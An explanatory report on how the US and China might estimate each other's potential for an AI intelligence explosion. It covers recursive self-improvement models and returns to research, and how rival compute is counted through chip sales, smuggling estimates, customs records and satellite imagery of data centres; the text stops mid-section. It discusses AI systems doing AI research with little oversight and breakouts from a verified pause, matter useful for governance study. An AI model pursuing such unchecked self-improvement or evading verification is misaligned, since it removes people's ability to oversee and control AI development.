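# Estimating a rival's intelligence-explosion potential: distrust, acceleration and the problem of a US–China AI pause

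## What does it mean to estimate a rival's intelligence-explosion potential?

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether one is possible, but the United States and China still have to form a view, because people inside and outside the AI industry are asking governments to slow or pause development before one begins. A government considering such a request cannot be sure that its rival will hold back too, and it does not know how close the rival already is to AI that improves itself.

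Axios' *First look* reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes scenarios of AI development, proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, argued for a milder slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which companies would keep training models but raise their capability slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason rests on an estimate of how far China could get during a pause, because how much the United States would lose by pausing depends on it.

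### From Good's machine to present usage

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted to get there quickly: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also made the first estimate of when an intelligence explosion might come, which was too early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

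Good's argument relies on a repeated step. As Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the stricter sense of the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who used it to mean improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not merely in its performance at some task.

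*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI self-improvement can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres working together, with each cycle of improvement adding to the capacity for the next. It need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. An intelligence service would therefore have to watch how a whole research organisation works, because it could miss the process if it looked only for a self-rewriting program.

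*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so it partly reflects the views of people inside the companies concerned. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. It concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

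Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun. The glossary of *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a less demanding definition than theirs, in which each generation of AI develops a more advanced one faster than the previous generation did, so that capability grows exponentially. Two governments applying these two definitions to the same programme could disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

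### Help, delegation and a loop that sustains itself

Most AI used in research today either assists a researcher or does research under direction. As an assistant, it might write a piece of code or explain a failed test, and the researcher then decides what to do next. Under direction, it plans and runs experiments toward a goal set by a person, working for hours or days before someone checks the result. OpenAI's plans further distinguish an autonomous AI "research intern", which still works on problems that someone else has chosen, from a fully automated research system. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted the first by late 2026 and the second by 2028, according to Lermen (2026).

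Chan and colleagues call a loop self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even when the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay constant. They take this definition from economists who study the subject, and they regard such a loop as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Removing people from AI research does not by itself meet that condition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system able to build its own successor will do AI research with no human involvement. Each improvement might still be harder for such a system than the one before, and its progress could slow down. Whether progress would speed up or slow down is a mathematical question as well as an engineering one.

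The distinction also explains how two seemingly conflicting statements from September 2026 can both be right. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. AI can speed up AI research well before it can sustain the acceleration alone.

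The useful quantity for an estimator is recursive capability, the degree to which a programme's own AI speeds up its AI research. This differs from the share of work that AI carries out. Anthropic reports that its systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, but if the other 74% contains the slow steps, the work overall may go only a little faster.

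### The vocabulary of a race and a pause

Several terms recur in any discussion of what the two countries might do.

- **Compute** is the computing power of AI chips, often counted in units of one Nvidia H100 chip (H100-equivalents). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rivals, notes that customer service, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. A count of chips does not reveal how many of them do research.
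- **The frontier** is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. A national frontier is the highest level reached in that country.
- **Lag** is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. It differs from catch-up time, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped.
- **A pause** is a halt to raising capability at the frontier. Existing systems stay in use, and safety research may continue.
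- **A breakout** is a secret or sudden advance by one party to a pause. The response window is the time the other party has to detect the breakout and answer it before it becomes decisive.
- **Verification** is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's plan, as Gan describes it, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

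A follower's lag is easy to confuse with its catch-up time, which is how long it would need to draw level if the leader halted. The two can differ greatly. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up. This is because part of its progress comes from diffusion of the leader's ideas, models or outputs. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to borrow and has to rely on its own slower research. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project as assumptions, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure the actual position of China or any other follower.

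### Four questions in one estimate

A programme's intelligence-explosion potential is how likely it is to reach an intelligence explosion, how soon it would do so, and how fast it would then advance. A government deciding whether to pause also needs to know whether it would detect a rival's approaching explosion in advance. A rival that trails in released models can do well on some of these four questions and badly on others.

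**Whether a rival can close the loop** depends on which parts of AI research its systems can do and whether the results go into building the next system. A released chatbot is weak evidence of this, because a developer may put its best work into internal research tools. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark built by a Chinese institute in Shenzhen. It makes it easier to use AI to write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Clark sees this as help for China's own form of recursive self-improvement. Better kernels could speed up a laboratory's research without making its public chatbot seem more capable. But writing kernels is one of many steps in AI research, and a benchmark for it is little evidence of whether AI can do the others.

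As a first guess, a rival six months behind might close the loop six months after the leader. Diffusion of the leader's advances could make that happen sooner. In Gan's model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but that share is calculated from an assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly. The rival could take longer if the leader stopped publishing and guarded its models better. The same lag also represents a much larger capability gap once progress has accelerated. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months.

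**How fast the rival would then advance** depends heavily on compute, and also on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips available to one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. By that estimate, a rival with a tenth of the chips would have about a tenth of the workforce and less capacity for experiments, so it might close the loop on time and then advance slowly. American officials and companies believe that China has this weakness. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,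 Bessent says*. Both favour restrictions on chip sales to China and so have a policy to defend, which means their statements need checking against a count of the chips.

**Would outsiders notice in time?** Developers use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could happen without any external sign. Researchers interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* were fairly relaxed about this, and most believed that the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because a company's valuation depends on showing investors its best work. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, expected that incentive to weaken once internal systems did most of the research, since a company could then gain more by keeping them to itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre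 at Georgetown University, finds that people start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence may not resolve their disagreement. An extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

A state also needs to notice a breakout early enough to respond. If it has six months to do so, reliable evidence in the eighth month comes too late.

### The estimators and the estimated

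Companies build the frontier systems in both countries. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and xAI also compete. DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer to persuade many Americans that the gap between the two countries was small. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier and that DeepSeek now could too. Other prominent Chinese developers include Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Huawei designs chips meant to replace Nvidia's.

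The two governments control the rules, the export licences and the intelligence services, but they do not necessarily know what the laboratories know. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either inadequately cover the internal use of AI for research or fail to specify what companies must report. An official in Washington may therefore be unsure how close the American companies are to an intelligence explosion, which makes a comparison with China uncertain on both sides. Chinese analysts can read the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own automation, but these are incomplete and self-reported.

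Neither government has accepted a pause. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November 2026 that President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments did agree in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

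### Why the estimate does not stand still

An estimate of a rival's AI programme can change the programme. Suppose American analysts conclude that China is a year away from fully automating AI research. The US government rejects a pause and urges its laboratories to hurry. Analysts in Beijing see the American acceleration, draw the same conclusion about the United States, and move more chips and people into automated research. China is now closer than it would have been, so the first estimate looks accurate, but it helped to bring about what it predicted. Diffusion adds to the effect. In Gan's model, a wider gap gives the follower more to borrow, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up the follower.

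Racing also makes evidence about a rival's progress less reliable. Chan and colleagues note that the prospect of one state turning a modest lead into a decisive one could prompt its rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A state that fears such action has good reason to hide its progress, while one that wants to deter others has reason to exaggerate it.

A low estimate can be self-defeating in the same way. A government that believes its rival is far behind may hold back without asking for inspections, which gives the rival the time and secrecy to catch up. An estimate can also go out of date during a pause, even if both sides honour it. In Gan's model the stock of chips keeps growing while capability stands still, so a rival that would have needed a year to catch up at the start of the pause could do it in less time later.

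## What decides whether an AI programme can accelerate itself?

Once AI systems do AI research, the research speeds up if better software enlarges the automated workforce faster than further improvements become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the model behind many estimates of the balance between these two rates.

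The model starts at the point where AI can do every task in AI research, and it holds the stock of chips fixed from then on. Any further progress has to come from software, which here means everything except hardware: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the programs that let an AI use tools. Eth and Davidson call runaway progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion. They expect the real stock of chips to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely than the model implies.

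### From better software to more researchers

When researchers find a way to do the same work with less computing power, the same chips can run more or better automated researchers, which then look for the next improvement.

Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, expect the AI workforce to match millions of top researchers. But the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until efficiency improved.

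Eth and Davidson illustrate how the loop can speed up or slow down with an imaginary laboratory whose AI researchers write papers. At first, its chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

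Suppose the work grows by only half at each step, from two papers to three, then four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would slow real progress at some point, though nobody knows how far away they are.

### What r measures

The returns to research, written r, express this comparison as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Eth and Davidson also count gains in ability. They treat a gain as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI systems' total intellectual output as doubling their efficiency would.

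If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much work as the last. A workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time, so growth is exponential. For any r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The doublings therefore come faster when r is above 1, while below 1 each takes longer than the last and the boost from automation fades. The slowing laboratory above has an r of about 0.6, and the accelerating one about 1.7.

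Automating AI research can give software progress a large boost even if the boost fades. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They judge this very roughly similar to the current yearly improvement in frontier systems, which also depends on more and better chips. An agreement that froze the number of chips but allowed automated software research could therefore be followed by a year of progress at something like today's pace, even without an intelligence explosion.

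Nobody can measure r in a fully automated laboratory yet, so Eth and Davidson infer it from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Their main figure comes from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured the fall in the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a given standard between 2012 and 2022, and used the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

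Epoch's central estimates of r in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. A preliminary internal analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge weaknesses in these figures. A count of authors does not reflect changes in how good the researchers are. The image-recognition data measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Researchers also had more chips every year, whereas the model assumes fixed hardware. After adjusting for that difference, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. They still think a software intelligence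 explosion is fairly likely if nobody acts to prevent it, but they are not confident.

### An illustration: r just above and just below 1

The figures below illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. They are for a hypothetical case in which research effort grows in step with software efficiency and the first doubling takes six months, about the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for AI software in 2025.

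| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.1 | Months needed if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Third | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Fourth | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| All five | about 27 | about 35 |

The two programmes have opposite futures, but their second doublings differ by less than four weeks. Measurements of software progress are much less precise than that. Epoch estimates, in a figure Eth and Davidson cite, that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The difference is easier to see by the fifth doubling, but by then more than two years have passed.

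The example also shows that r above 1 need not mean a sudden explosion. At 1.1, the time per doubling would take about eight years to shrink to zero. Results vary much more across Eth and Davidson's whole range. Five doublings would take about 17 months if r were 2, and more than 15 years if it were 0.5.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. A system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. An analyst who sees a rival speed up cannot conclude that its system is self-amplifying, because more staff or chips could have the same effect.

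### Experiments need computing power

In Forethought's basic model, chips serve only to run automated researchers. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips for experiments will not produce ten times as many results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments.

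Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. Small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check designs for errors before running them and stop each experiment as soon as its result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

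Nobody has shown how far these substitutes would go. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), which they also cite, supports the objection more strongly. The algorithms used in the first and longest phase of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, but by only 1.5 times at small scale. Many past improvements may therefore have depended on having more chips each year, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run out of usable improvements.

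Another possible explanation for this pattern, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods suited to large systems because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed stock, they might look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. An American improvement designed for very large training runs may be worth less to a Chinese developer with fewer chips, but the shortage also gives that developer a reason to look for improvements that American laboratories have neglected.

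Training takes time as well as chips. The longest phase of training a frontier system can last several months, and software cannot double every few days if each improvement requires a new run that long. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, the laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

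### Some tasks stay with people

If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times faster, however capable the AI became. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic because they expect researchers freed from the other tasks to all work on the last 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before. That might be enough to automate it. But if the last tasks need a kind of judgement that AI systems do not acquire, the limit remains.

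Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling because the other process hasn't changed. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If the low-level programs on a chip already achieve 50% of its potential, perfecting them can only double its output. The same ceiling applies to China's attempt to have AI write such programs for Huawei's chips. This work could speed up Chinese research for a while, but could not sustain an intelligence explosion alone.

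### Ideas get harder to find

In most industries, steady progress has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found this pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. The pattern is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first seems, because better AI software can add to the workforce that improves AI software, while a better variety of wheat does not help breed the next one. The definition of r already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but it is uncertain whether they do so faster than the workforce grows.

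A test by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that AI agents doing research may exhaust the easy ideas quickly. METR had agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labour fell much less, with each 1% gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are not a reliable guide to whole research programmes.

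### Are present feedback loops strong enough?

Forethought's model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and eight co-authors ask whether the partly automated laboratories of 2026 already have a loop that can sustain its own acceleration. Two of them work at METR, which wants the answer to help it judge whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years (METR research note, 2026).

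They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and corresponds to r
- the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort
- the amount by which more efficient software raises capability

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that raising this score by one point takes roughly a 15% gain in efficiency. With a return to research of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

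The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of that period. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. This gives an actual gain of about 9% a point, compounded, so they conclude that present loops are probably too weak to accelerate AI progress by themselves.

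They consider the fourfold figure too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth about 4%. The speedup in engineers' work also overstates the speedup in research, because labour is only one input to research.

The conclusion is also less secure because the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each new point is worth more than the one before. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, those points would have been enough to meet the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the estimated gain. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again.

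The calculation is some evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence against one starting soon, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule that out.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

CSET's finding that new evidence may not resolve the disagreement came from a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levelled off early. Each group's assumptions let it explain away evidence against its view.

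People who expected slow AI progress and people who expected fast progress could each find reasons to discount evidence against their view. AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that performance would soon catch up. When AI became able to do more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw a process that would speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Those who expected slow progress thought the automated tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

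CSET also describes a scenario in which people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research might then become very fast while people remained essential to it. Early on, this scenario would look much like the approach to full automation.

CSET ranks research tasks by difficulty, from engineering to running experiments, proposing new ones and setting the direction of a whole programme. Full automation requires all of them, so evidence about the hardest tasks would be the most informative, but there may be little of it until shortly before AI can do them. CSET still recommends collecting more data, because the current evidence is mostly what companies choose to release.

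Both groups can track the number that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, but they could still disagree about what a change in it means. If the gain per point rose from 9% to 16%, one analyst could report that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, while another could call it a temporary speed-up in tasks that are easy to automate.

### What an outside estimator would need

An analyst trying to judge a rival's programme from outside would need to estimate five inputs:

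- Compute. A count of a rival's chips helps to estimate the pace of its research but does not show whether r is above 1. The stock can also grow because of AI progress, since more capable systems earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, slower than the one through software.
- The share of compute given to research. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, use most of their research computing power for work other than final training runs. An analyst who looked only at the computing power behind released models would therefore miss most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI systems as researchers.
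- The degree of automation, including which tasks still wait for people. CSET suggests looking at how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, since this would show how far managers trust the AI's judgement.
- The returns to research, r. This is probably more a property of the technology than of a country, so American analysts could learn something about China's r from American laboratories, and Chinese analysts could do the reverse. The value could still differ between programmes if improvements are easier to find with more chips.
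- Access to others' ideas, including diffusion from the other country. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements shared between organisations can make a whole research field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. An analyst who assessed Chinese laboratories one at a time could therefore underestimate them as a group.

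## How much of a rival's computing power can be seen from outside?

Compute leaves more physical evidence than the other inputs to AI research. Factories must make the chips, carriers must ship them, and operators must house them in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. An analyst can count chips at any of these stages but can't tell from the counts what the chips are being used for.

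### Sales and production records

A few companies design almost all of the world's AI chips, so their sales are the easiest place to start. Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage to work out how many chips have been sold, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave the world total when Epoch released the data in January 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay that draws on Epoch's figures, puts sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

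Such totals go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the total from a year ago is only about 40% of today's. Sales records also show who bought a chip, which may not be who uses it. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's.

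Analysts estimate China's AI chip output by looking at what limits production. Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. Even allowing for stockpiled and smuggled memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches a similar figure by starting from the number of chips. Even if Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, which the article considers very generous, they would provide only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The article argues for keeping export controls, but its generous assumption about Huawei weakens that case.

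### Customs records and export licences

Customs records show which countries AI chips enter. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

These records are crude. Customs codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas, so analysts have to guess how much of each category is AI hardware. Smugglers also lie on the forms. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers were declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country.

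Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal signs of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries can also record goods in transit differently.

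Export licences set an upper limit on legal trade, but an analyst needs delivery records to estimate how many chips a rival has received. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a US rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in the same year. Actual sales could be lower, because applicants must certify that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, and China's government can block the imports. It restricted imports of an earlier chip, the H20, after the United States lifted its own restrictions in July 2025. Delivery records for the H20 give a fairly firm estimate that China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the American ban of April 2025.

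### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to count smuggled chips. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, it used indictments and press investigations to add up the chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of them from a single American case over Supermicro servers. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell,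 which gave a median of about 700,000.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 alleged chips were real, the total number smuggled would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and three million at 10%.

The combined range also looks more precise than it should. Epoch averaged random draws from its two estimates, which narrowed the interval without adding any evidence. Other estimates fall within the range, but they share some assumptions with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch borrowed from CNAS's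 method for its own model of resale. All three estimates still imply that smuggling is too large to ignore, as CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded in 2025.

### Data centres from above

Satellite images can show where chips are running, regardless of who sold them. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then studies satellite images of them. Three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

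The cooling equipment matters most because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat the units can remove, which indicates roughly how much power is available to the computers. They then infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and estimate the number of chips by dividing the power by what each chip and its supporting hardware would use.

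Epoch's researchers saw seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

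Estimating compute from power adds another error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, lists 81,000 on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt, because Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. An analyst who mistook smuggled Nvidia chips for Huawei's could therefore greatly underestimate a site's computing power.

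Horinger also shows how much an outsider can learn about a site in China. Epoch followed the construction building by building from October 2023. Its researchers judged that a building was operating when images showed water vapour above the cooling towers or coloured streaks where fans were turning. They estimated future capacity partly from a local government's notice that one building had passed its completion checks. They had to assume which chips were inside. For a building under construction, they also assumed that about 76% of the racks would be in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district.

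Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The overall gap between the US and China is smaller.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary optical images can show. One of its two cases is Khazna's 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The company may have meant the metal supports visible in later images, but those were only nearing completion in August. Khazna also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a date that fitted the images better.

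The other case is the original Colossus site in Memphis, where the study identified substations, gas turbines and both kinds of cooling equipment. Epoch estimated the site's power capacity at 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The study recommends optical images for tracking construction but considers them poorly suited to finding unknown sites or monitoring work inside finished buildings. An image taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of computers will stand, but later images show only the outside. Thermal cameras, which the study suggests as a subject for further research, might reveal whether a finished site is busy.

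Epoch AI's database of AI data centers has quickly become more complete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. In December the estimate was 46%, but with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States.

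Smaller sites are the main gap in what can be seen from outside. Epoch warns that data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and some of them occupy ordinary commercial buildings. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, twenty 50 MW sites would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as many as Horinger. Large training runs might be hard to spread over so many sites, but a developer could run small experiments and automated researchers at separate ones.

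### Electricity, permits and company statements

Power records can confirm or correct an estimate from images. American developers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources of evidence, including cooling equipment, gas turbines and direct reports of capacity. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

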